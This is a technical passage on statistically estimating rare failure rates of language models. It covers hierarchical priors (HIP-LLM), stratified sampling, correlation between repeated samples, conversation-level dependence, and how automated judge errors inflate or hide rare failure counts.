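After testing each category, an assessor has to combine the results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a method called HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability for large language models). It divides use into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++ for coding. Each subdomain has its own success probability, θ, and its test data are the number of correct results, C, out of N tasks.

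The subdomains of one domain share information. Before the tests, each θ has a Beta distribution with parameters μν and (1 − μ)ν, where μ is the typical success probability in the domain and ν is a measure of how closely the subdomains cluster around it. For given values of μ and ν, the estimate of θ after testing is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

so the domain counts as ν additional tests with a success rate of μ. Statisticians call this partial pooling. With μ = 0.9 and ν = 50, a subdomain that passes all of 20 tests gets an estimate of 93%, pulled well down towards its neighbours, while one that passes all of 2,000 gets 99.8%. The method does not fix μ and ν in advance. They have prior distributions of their own, a Beta distribution with parameters a and b for μ and a Gamma distribution with parameters c and d for ν, and the data from all the subdomains update them.

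Each domain's estimate is independent of the others, so failures in coding tasks don't change the estimate for legal tasks. The argument for this is that the two rely on largely separate skills. That may be reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it is doubtful for failures with a common cause, such as a badly worded system prompt or a broken filter. An assessor who suspects a link can treat both domains as subdomains of a larger one.

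A domain's success probability is the average of its subdomains' θ values, weighted by their shares of use. The model's success probability is the average of its domains' success probabilities, weighted in the same way, and subtracting it from 1 gives p. For n-demand reliability, the method raises the model's success probability to the power n and averages the result over everything that remains uncertain.

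HIP-LLM is "imprecise" because it uses a range of priors instead of a single one. An assessor might believe that a domain's success rate is between 80% and 90%, with about as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would justify. Setting b = 2 and varying a from 8 to 18 puts the mean of μ between 0.8 and 0.9. Setting d = 0.1 and varying c from 3 to 10 puts the mean of ν between 30 and 100. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many combinations of values within these ranges and reports the lowest and highest results as an envelope instead of a single curve.

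For rare failures the envelope can be wide. If a subdomain passes 1,000 tests without a failure, and μ and ν are held at the extremes of that example, the estimated failure probability ranges from 0.3% to 1.8%. The full method would narrow this range because it would also update μ and ν from the data. But to use HIP-LLM for one-in-a-million failures, an assessor would need ranges of belief about probabilities that small, which are hard to defend, as the previous section showed.

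Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models, with two sets of programming tasks and two of reading comprehension. They had no real usage data, so they weighted the data sets by size, which made coding 15% of "use" and reading 85%. They present this as a demonstration, not as a way to find a profile. They then changed the mix of the two reading sets. One, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the other, RACE-H, has multiple-choice questions from school exams. On these tests, which also appear in the first section, GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Simple weighting of those scores gives the following results, assuming that tasks are independent.

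| Mix of BoolQ and RACE-H | GPT-4o: success rate | GPT-4o: ten successes in a row | Sonnet 4.5: success rate | Sonnet 4.5: ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 50% and 50% | 73% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 10% and 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The two models look similar with the first mix, but with the last, Sonnet 4.5 is almost 40 times as likely to complete ten tasks. The example is better evidence about weights than about GPT-4o, because the paper's results for that model are inconsistent. GPT-4o is last of the four on RACE-H by 27 points in the table of scores, but the description of the plotted results ranks it second.

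A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% gives some idea of how much accurate weights improve estimates. Each method used 1,900 simulated tasks. The estimate from a plain model with uniform priors was off by 1.3 percentage points when the weights came from the sizes of the data sets and by 0.8 points when it used the true weights. The same change moved HIP-LLM's central estimates from 57.1–57.5% to 57.4–58.2%. Every method's 90% interval contained the true value with either set of weights, so the simulation doesn't establish that HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods.

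Nobody has yet shown that HIP-LLM also works for rare failures, at rates such as one in 10,000 or one in a million. The failure rates in its four data sets ranged from about 9% to 58%. The envelope covers uncertainty about the priors, which moved the central estimate by less than a percentage point in the simulation, whereas changing the reading mix moved GPT-4o's success rate by 28 points. HIP-LLM can accept a probability distribution for the weights, but its published results use fixed weights.

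### Testing some categories more than others

With known weights, a tester doesn't have to test each category in proportion to its use. Stratified sampling tests each category separately, in whatever numbers are convenient, and then combines the failure rates:

estimated p = Σ (weight of category × failures in category / tests in category)

The bank assistant from the first section shows how much testing this can save. Its balance queries (90% of use) never failed, disputes (9.9%) failed once in 10,000 times, and refunds (0.1%) failed once in 100. A random test of 100,000 conversations would include about 100 refunds and produce two failures on average, with a standard error of about 70% of p. If the tester instead runs 90,000 disputes and 10,000 refunds, the expected number of failures is 109 and the standard error falls to 17% of p. Random sampling would need 1.7 million conversations to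 reach the same standard error.

However, the tester has to know that balance queries never fail. Suppose that 10,000 of them pass. The 95% upper bound for that category is 3 in 10,000, and because the category makes up 90% of use, it can add as much as 27 in 100,000 to the bound on p, whose true value is 2 in 100,000. Stratified sampling can make an estimate more precise with relatively few tests, but a bound on the total still requires a great many tests of the most common category, or some other reason to believe that it rarely fails.

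In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven sampling methods on a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The model was wrong on 8% to 11% of the reviews in three data sets. Each method selected reviews to check, in most cases using the model's confidence in its label, and then estimated the model's accuracy on the whole data set. The researchers repeated every experiment 30 times.

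With 200 checks, simple random sampling found between 16 and 23 wrong labels on average, about as many as expected from the error rates. Stratified sampling, which grouped reviews by the model's confidence, found 70 to 79, but its accuracy estimates were worse than those from random sampling, which were among the best throughout. This is probably because most of its checks went to reviews labelled with low confidence and few went to the majority labelled with high confidence. If a group holds 90% of the reviews but gets only 20 checks, each error found there moves the estimate by 4.5 points. An adaptive method called DeepEST found 72 to 76 errors in the two larger data sets and still estimated accuracy better than stratified sampling did.

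So a method that finds many failures may estimate their frequency poorly, even when it weights the results correctly. How far the comparison applies to chat models is uncertain. DistilBERT gives a single probability for its label, which testers can use to sort the inputs, whereas a chat model gives probabilities for fragments of text but not for whether the whole answer is acceptable. When only one answer in 100,000 is bad, testers may also have no group of visibly doubtful cases to concentrate on.

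### When the weight itself is unknown

Asgari and colleagues knew exactly how many reviews were in each group, but testers of a deployed model usually have to estimate each category's share of use. For a small, dangerous category, that estimate can be the largest source of uncertainty in the calculation.

Suppose that a general assistant gives a harmful answer to one in 100 questions about medicine doses for infants, and that tests have bounded its failure probability on everything else at one in a million. If infant-dose questions make up one in a million conversations, they add a negligible one in 100 million to p. If they make up one in 1,000, they add one in 100,000, which is ten times the bound on all other use. Testing the model on more of these questions would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range of possible contributions to p, because that range depends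 on how often people ask them.

Only data about use can narrow the uncertainty about a category's share of conversations. If a random sample of 10,000 logged conversations contains no questions about infant doses, their share could still be 3 in 10,000, and their contribution to p could be 3 in a million. Getting that contribution below one in 10 million takes a sample of 300,000 conversations with no such questions. If the questions really make up one conversation in 10,000, no amount of sampling can bring the estimate that low, because their true contribution is one in a million. The tester also has to split the allowed chance of error between the two estimates. Two separate 95% bounds, one on the share and one on the failure rate within the category, guarantee only 90% confidence when multiplied together. For 95% overall, each must hold at 97.5%, which raises the 3 in the rule of three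 to 3.7.

Without logs, a range of weights is easier to defend than a single figure. In the reading example, suppose a customer knows only that exam-style questions will make up between 10% and 50% of the work. The customer can then expect GPT-4o to fail on 13% to 27% of tasks, and should plan for 27%. When the same calculation is applied to the infant doses, the highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest. In that case, a developer may find it cheaper to cut the 1% failure rate, for instance by sending every such question to a pharmacist, than to find out how often parents ask.

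## When do more samples add less evidence?

A tester who has a prompt that represents real use can easily run it ten times to get ten times as many outputs. The evidence about the failure probability p usually grows by much less than tenfold, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Similar problems arise when test questions share a document, when test conversations come from a few users, and when one conversation contains many tasks.

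### Ten samples of one prompt

Suppose that a tester draws k prompts from the operational profile and takes m samples of each. The variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome, p(1 − p), has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) measures how much the per-prompt failure probability q differs between prompts. E[q(1 − q)] is the average randomness that remains once the prompt is fixed. Repeated sampling averages out the randomness within prompts but not the differences between them, so the variance of the estimated failure rate is

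(Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/m) / k

Write r for the share of the variance that lies between prompts, Var(q) / (p(1 − p)), which is also the correlation between two samples of the same prompt. The variance of the estimate then becomes

p(1 − p)/(km) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The first factor is the variance that km independent trials would give. Survey statisticians call the second factor the design effect. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information.

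With 1,000 prompts, ten samples of each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 10,000 outputs are equivalent to about 1,800 independent trials. Taking 100 samples of each prompt raises the effective sample size only to 1,980, and the limit is k/r, or 2,000, however many samples are taken. In the rare-input model from the first section, failures depend only on the prompt, so r = 1 and 1,000 samples of each of 100 prompts count as 100 tests. In the rare-output model, r = 0, so all 100,000 samples count as independent tests.

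When failures are rare, r is almost exactly the chance that a prompt that just failed will fail again on the next sample, so a tester can estimate r by rerunning the prompts that failed. If nothing failed, the test gives no information about r. Suppose a tester samples each of 1,000 prompts ten times and sees no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000 if r = 0, and about 16 in 10,000 if r = 0.5. A tester who knows nothing about r can count prompts instead of outputs, which gives a bound of 30 in 10,000.

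### How strong the correlation is

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured r for seven open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per answer. On the easier of two sets of answers, r ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In the main test with the lowest r, doubling the judgements to 20 would raise the equivalent number only from 1.81 to 1.89. r had no apparent relation to model size. Asking the models to rate each question's difficulty helped little, because the ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variance.

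Scores on a scale show a similar pattern. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The correlations were 0.58 and 0.77.

Errors were common in Zhang and Martinez's experiment, so these values of r may not apply to rare failures. The AIRBench results for Gemma 3n E4B in the first section are a little closer to the rare-failure case. In the run with five samples per prompt, about 180 unsafe answers came from 84 prompts. r must have been between roughly 0.3 and 0.7, depending on how those answers were divided among the prompts. Nobody seems to have measured r for failures as rare as one in 10,000.

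### When repeated sampling is the right test

For a fixed number of outputs, one sample per prompt gives the most precise estimate of p. A provider with millions of logged prompts has little reason to repeat any of them, unless it wants to know how concentrated the failures are. Repetition makes more sense if prompts are expensive. If a prompt costs c times as much as a sample, the most efficient number of samples per prompt is

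m = √(c(1 − r)/r)

Suppose writing and checking a prompt costs $5 and each sample costs two cents, so c = 250. The best number of samples per prompt is then about 16 if r = 0.5, and five if r = 0.9. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests adding samples until the variance within prompts, divided by the number of samples per prompt, is much smaller than the variance between prompts. In his example, the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one sample per prompt, two cut the variance of the estimate by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more can never cut it by more than two thirds.

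Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is also right when the prompt is fixed in use. If a company runs the same prompt every minute to check a sensor reading, it needs to know q for that prompt, and samples in separate sessions are independent once the prompt is fixed. A product with 20 fixed prompts can be tested the same way if the test covers all 20 and weights each by how often it is used.

Keita Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, takes its name from electronics, where engineers use heat or high voltage to make failures appear sooner. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, he ran 90 AIRBench prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, on GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. He sampled each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Temperature controls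 how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely text. At temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of its 9,000 outputs and Gemma in 19.5%. Harmful answers made up 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs and 5.4% of Gemma's. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's other failures were incoherent text, while most of Gemma's were answers that didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request.

These rates are less precise than they would be if the 9,000 outputs were independent. With independent outputs, the 95% margin on Gemma's 19.5% would be 0.8 percentage points. If r is close to 1, which is plausible at temperature 0, the margin is about 8 points. Broadwater acknowledges that correlation could make intervals based on independence too narrow, and he avoids the problem in the temperature comparison by resampling whole prompts to calculate the error bars. He also finds that the estimates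 stabilize after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, but they stabilize at the average for these 90 prompts, and another 90 could give a quite different figure. His projection of 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma likewise applies only to traffic that resembles these prompts.

Another problem with the paper's main comparison is that the two tests must have differed in something besides the number of samples. A conventional test with three samples per prompt gave Gemma a safety score of 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B a score of 0.989, and Broadwater argues that repeated sampling revealed a difference that this test had missed. But more samples make an average more precise without changing its expected value. His scoring rule gives one point for a safe answer and half a point for an answer that is not harmful but fails to refuse. Under that rule, Gemma's results over 100 samples imply an expected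 score of about 0.88 for any number of samples, and the gap between 0.88 and 0.978 is much too large to be due to chance.

Testing at temperature 0 also makes repetition less useful. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can also change the model's behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, so a test at one setting would have given the wrong rate for a service that used the other.

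### Shared documents and users

Miller brought a standard correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, into language model evaluation. A cluster is a group of related outcomes, such as answers to questions about the same passage. For n outcomes s₁ … sₙ with average s̄, the formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different outcomes from the same cluster. If two related questions tend to fail together, their products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The analyst doesn't have to know r or make the clusters equal in size.

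Miller compared clustered standard errors with ordinary ones on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so about nine questions provided as much information as one independent question. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies the clustering correction to repeated samples of the same question.

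The correction works less well for rare failures. If a test has no failures, every outcome equals the average, so both standard errors are zero. If a test has five failures, all involving the same document, the estimate rests on a single cluster, and the tester has learned mainly that one document causes failures.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Suppose 200 volunteers each give a tester 50 conversations, and r between conversations from the same person is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the 10,000 conversations provide about as much evidence as 1,700 independent ones. Drawing 10,000 conversations at random from a day's traffic of 100 million largely avoids this problem, because few of them will come from the same person.

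### Dependence within a conversation

The order of tasks can also matter in a long conversation. An early mistake stays in the text that the model reads before each later answer, and can lead to further mistakes. HIP-LLM, the method described in the previous section, assumes that every task starts in a new session. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption by adding a hidden Markov model.

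The model assumes that a conversation is always in one of K states, which nobody can observe directly. In state s, the next task succeeds with probability θₛ. The conversation then moves to state s′ with probability Aₛₛ′, which depends only on the current state. Write Rₛ(n) for the probability that the next n tasks all succeed, starting from state s. Then

Rₛ(1) = θₛ

Rₛ(n) = θₛ Σ Aₛₛ′ Rₛ′(n − 1)

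where the sum runs over all states s′. In words, the current task must succeed, the conversation moves to a new state or stays where it is, and the remaining n − 1 tasks must succeed from there. Averaging over the possible starting states gives the n-demand reliability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that conversations spend 1% of their time in a bad state. One in ten answers fails in that state and none fail outside it, so the average failure rate is one in 1,000 answers. A conversation in the bad state has a 90% chance of still being there for the next answer. If failures were independent, 2.0% of conversations with 20 answers would contain at least one. Only 1.3% do, because the failures cluster in fewer conversations. But once an answer has failed, the next one has a 9% chance of failing, while the first answer in a new conversation has a 0.1% chance, so a user who sees a failure would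 do better to start again.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues tested the model on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each language model answered reasoning questions from BoolQ and then RACE-H in one continuous conversation, and programming tasks from DS-1000 and then MBPP in another. The researchers fitted versions with one to four states to the first 70% of each session and compared how well each version predicted the rest. The one-state version treats outcomes as independent over time.

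Using more than one state improved predictions for Claude on reasoning and GPT-5.2 on coding, while one state worked best for Claude on coding and GPT-5.2 on reasoning. The evidence for dependence in the first two cases was weak. The researchers chose three states for both, which made the held-out results only about 1.2 times as probable as with one state for Claude and 1.3 times for GPT-5.2.

The paper also reports that the hidden Markov model gives much wider intervals than HIP-LLM for Claude's reasoning, and takes this as a sign that assuming independence causes overconfidence. But much of the extra width probably comes from the hidden Markov model having more parameters to estimate. In the paper's own checks, shuffling the results should have destroyed any dependence on order, yet the model's 95% interval grew slightly, from 22 to 23 percentage points. On simulated data with no dependence,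 its interval was 15 points wide, while HIP-LLM's was less than 3. On simulated data with strong dependence, the hidden Markov model predicted much better than HIP-LLM, so it can detect a strong effect.

The states fitted to Claude's reasoning results had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and each had at least a 93% chance of continuing to the next task. If a session followed the fitted transitions for long enough, it would spend 23% of its tasks in the worst state and succeed on about 69% of all tasks, compared with the estimate of 89% for the next task. This gap is a reason to be careful with the fitted model's predictions for long sessions.

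The sessions were also artificial because they strung together unrelated benchmark questions, whereas real users ask follow-up questions, correct mistakes and give up. The researchers accept that their results are not direct evidence about how context builds up in real use. Also running the same questions in fresh sessions would show whether the earlier conversation made any difference. Zhao still lists dependence between interactions as an open research problem.

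If the claim is about whole conversations, a tester can count each conversation as one demand and avoid modelling the dependence between its answers. This leaves fewer trials, because a conversation with 20 answers counts only once. For an agent that works on one assignment for several days, even a large test may contain only a few hundred independent demands.

### When the assessor isn't sure

An assessor may believe that the tests are independent without being certain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out how much such a doubt matters. They add one parameter to the usual model, the probability λ that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ = p, the tests are independent. For small p, the chance that n tests all pass is about

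e^(−(1 − λ)pn)

so at λ = 0.9 a given bound takes ten times as many clean tests as it would under independence. At λ = 1, all the tests pass or all fail. A service with a failure probability of one in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) then applies conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that p is at most one in 100,000, and needs to show that p is below one in 10,000. The table applies the paper's method to this case, with a 5% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated.

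| Tests without failure | Confidence if surely independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls, although every test has passed. This happens because the worst prior allows only two serious explanations for a long clean run. Either p is exactly one in 100,000, or p is just above one in 10,000 and the tests are perfectly correlated. Under the first explanation, the service would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tests. Under the second, it would still have a 99.99% chance of a clean record, so each further success favours the second explanation.

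The fall in confidence depends on the assessor being unable to rule out perfect correlation. If they had grounds to say that λ is at most 0.5, confidence in this example would rise towards certainty again. It also wouldn't fall to zero if they could justify some belief that the service has no faults. A few failures can help too, because a failure followed by a success shows that the tests are not perfectly correlated. Enough later successes can then bring confidence close to 100%, though each failure greatly increases the testing required. However, if the assessor's prior confidence in positive correlation is at least as high as their confidence that the developers met their target, isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence at zero, however many successes follow.

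Salako and Zhao suggest some ordinary reasons why a clean run can mislead. The program that generates the tests may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the judge may miss failures when they happen. Starting each test in a new session removes the model's memory of earlier tasks, but every test still shares the same generator and judge. A team with a million clean conversations will probably learn more by checking whether its judge catches known failures than by running another million.

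## How do judging errors distort a rare failure rate?

The bounds in the earlier sections need a judge that makes no mistakes. Human review at $5 a conversation costs too much for large tests, so they depend on automated judges, which make two kinds of mistake. Write s for the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a real failure, and f for its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags an acceptable outcome. Then

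observed rate = p s + (1 − p) f

Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the judge flags 80% of failures (s) and 0.1% of acceptable conversations (f). In 100,000 conversations, it flags eight of the ten failures and about 100 of the 99,990 acceptable conversations. The observed rate is about 108 per 100,000, almost 11 times the true rate, and only 7% of the flags are correct.

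| True failures per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 99 | 899 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 180 | 44% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 108 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 101 | 0.8% |

The same judge measures a 1% failure rate quite well but is nearly useless at 1 in 100,000. If a developer cut failures from 10 to 1 per 100,000, flags would fall only from 108 to 101, and a rise in f from 0.10% to 0.11% would more than cancel that drop. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. When the true rate is 10 per 100,000, this judge is right 99.9% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

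### Correcting for false flags

The simplest correction is to have people review every flag. In the example, that means reading 108 conversations for $540 and confirming eight failures. The result estimates p × s, the rate of failures that the judge catches, so it leaves out the failures that the judge misses. The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the 100 false flags, they add two failures to the eight real ones.

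The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978, solves the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, with s and f estimated from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. For rare failures, the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. A team that estimates f from 10,000 acceptable conversations should expect ten false flags, give or take three. That uncertainty alone gives the estimate of p a standard error of 40 per 100,000, four times the true rate.

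The corrected estimate can be negative, and analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the correction turned any observed rate below 3.2% into zero, even though the true rate could still be above zero.

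Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's failure rate on a large set and subtracts the judge's average error on a small random sample that people have also labelled. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each estimator. Its simulations cover only true rates of 10% or more, but its formulas also apply to the example here. The table shows how many human labels each method needs for a standard error of 20% of p, assuming judge labels are free and unlimited.

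| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 250,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.0 million |
| PPI | 2.5 million |
| PPI++ | 235,000 |

Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI are far worse than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ saves only 6% of the labels. That saving equals the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, by a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). The saving would rise to 71% if f were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, a mistake about f biases their own estimator much more than an equal mistake about s, about 10,000 times more at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Under a condition given by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone in this example only if f is below about half of p.

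Acceptance tests have the same difficulty. In *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the tester converts the limit on p into a limit on flags, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. A limit of 10 failures per 100,000 becomes 108 flags. If f is estimated from 10,000 acceptable conversations, the allowance lowers the limit to about 56 flags. Even a service that never failed would average 100 flags, so it would almost certainly be rejected. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

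All the methods in the table use human labels from a random sample. Testers can reduce the number of labels they need by using the judge to choose which conversations people read. If the judge screens a million conversations, people could review all 1,080 that it flags and a random 62,500 of the rest. That takes about 64,000 labels, a quarter of what human labelling alone requires for the same nominal standard error. But the 62,500 unflagged conversations would contain only about one missed failure on average, with a 29% chance of none.

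### Failures the judge misses

Measuring the judge's sensitivity requires a collection of real failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a random audit would have to cover about 500,000 conversations to find 50 failures. At $5 per conversation, that would cost $2.5 million. If the judge had caught 40 of the 50, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would still run from 67% to 89%. The audit would also have measured the failure rate directly, so the judge would be useful only for later tests.

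Misses also loosen the zero-failure bound. If people review all the flags from n demands and confirm no failures, the rule of three applies to p × s, so the 95% upper bound on p is

3 / (s n)

The bound is 3.75/n at a sensitivity of 80% and 15/n at 20%. When s is an estimate, the tester has to split the allowed chance of error between s and the failure rate, as with the category weights earlier. If the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures, the bound becomes about 5.6/n. A test of 30,000 conversations then supports a bound of 1.9 in 10,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would support if the judge caught every failure. If the evidence can't rule out a sensitivity of zero, no number of clean tests gives a bound.

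Auditing a random sample of unflagged conversations doesn't reduce the amount people must read. To show that the judge misses fewer than 1 failure per 100,000 conversations, they must read 300,000 unflagged ones without finding a failure. They could get the same bound on p without a judge by reading 300,000 random conversations and finding no failures.

A cheaper approach is to run the judge on known failures from fault-finding tests, incident reports or examples written for the purpose. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen allows the calibration set to contain a much larger share of failures than real use does, provided s and f are the same in both. Plain PPI becomes biased when the shares differ. However, it is hard to check that s and f are the same. Known failures are probably easier to notice than the rest, and a collection built from the judge's own flags contains none of the failures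 the judge missed.

Judges that give scores can also help find failures. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling, in which comments are grouped by a classifier's score and people label a sample from each group. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people make the final decisions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) samples items with probabilities based on their score and number of views, and sets a minimum probability so that low-scoring items can still be drawn.

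Suppose the 1% of conversations with the highest scores contain 90% of the failures. At an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, people who read 5,000 of those conversations would find about 45 failures. The other 10% of failures would be spread over the remaining 99% of conversations at a rate of about 1 in 100,000, so people would probably find none even in a large sample. Scores greatly reduce the number of conversations people need to read to study failures that the judge scores highly, but they do little to bound how many failures receive low scores.

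### How accurate are current judges?

Few published checks report both error rates. In *SARSteer* (2025), which describes a safety method for models that take audio input, people labeled 500 outputs without seeing the judge's labels. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe outputs (1.6%) and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (14%). Such over-flagging may be acceptable for comparing attacks, but at that rate, 100,000 conversations with ten real failures would produce about 13,700 false flags. The false-positive rate should be lower in ordinary use, because the judge tended to flag harmless answers about dangerous topics, which are less common there.

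*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one human annotator on 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture of languages. They agreed closely on which responses were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A simpler detector that searched for fixed phrases missed most of the unsafe responses. Kappa combines both kinds of error into one number, so it can't be used in the formula. The samples in both studies are also far too small to establish the false-positive rates that rare failures require. Showing that f is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 acceptable outputs with no false flags.

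Judges do much worse on some material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that open models gave under attack, and found that four specialised safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance. These cases were unusually hard, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The result therefore doesn't show that judges are close to guessing on ordinary traffic, or how many failures the first judge missed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. Sensitivity can therefore be very low in the categories where users are least able to spot bad advice, and a single value of s would not show it.

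Adding more judges may not help. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously about some kinds of request and were still consistently wrong. The accuracy of three of the judges fell to between 17% and 30% when all the other judges were wrong. Zhao notes more generally that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share.

The software around a judge can also lower its sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automated check that could block a release reported none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But its scoring form had no category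 for such faults, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The release check didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that Rogan–Gladen can't recover a failure rate from a check that never flags anything. Testers therefore need to measure the sensitivity of the whole process, up to the count that enters the formula.

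A judge's error rates measured on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured Youden's J, which equals s − f, for judges marking answers to exam-style questions. On biology questions, the open model Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when marking Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, a value compatible with guessing, when marking Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's calibration for both could make the worse model look better, with an interval that excluded the true value. A provider that changes its service version should therefore recheck its judge on the new outputs.

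Fiedler recommends reporting J before trusting a corrected estimate, but a high J isn't enough when failures are rare. The judge in the worked example has a J of 0.80, higher than that of any judge in his main comparison, and Rogan–Gladen still needs 16 times as many human labels as direct counting.

### Severity and disputed failures

Many outcomes are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly failures, so evaluators often grade outcomes and count those at or above a chosen grade as failures. Zhao's billing example counts failures of "severity 3 or higher". *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a five-point scale on which partial compliance with a harmful request scores 3 and counts as harmful. Its labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. A study of actual harm would need a different rule and would get a lower rate from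 the same outputs.

When clear failures are rare, borderline cases can determine the measured rate. Suppose that 10 conversations per 100,000 are clear failures and another 100 are borderline. A strict reviewer who counts the borderline cases reports 110 failures per 100,000, while a lenient one reports 10, although neither has misread anything. Labelling more conversations won't settle the disagreement. The tester can report separate rates for clear and borderline cases, or write the rule more precisely and have the reviewers apply it to the same borderline cases. Zhao also recommends recording the rubric and judge versions, because a change in either can alter the measured rate even when the service hasn't changed.

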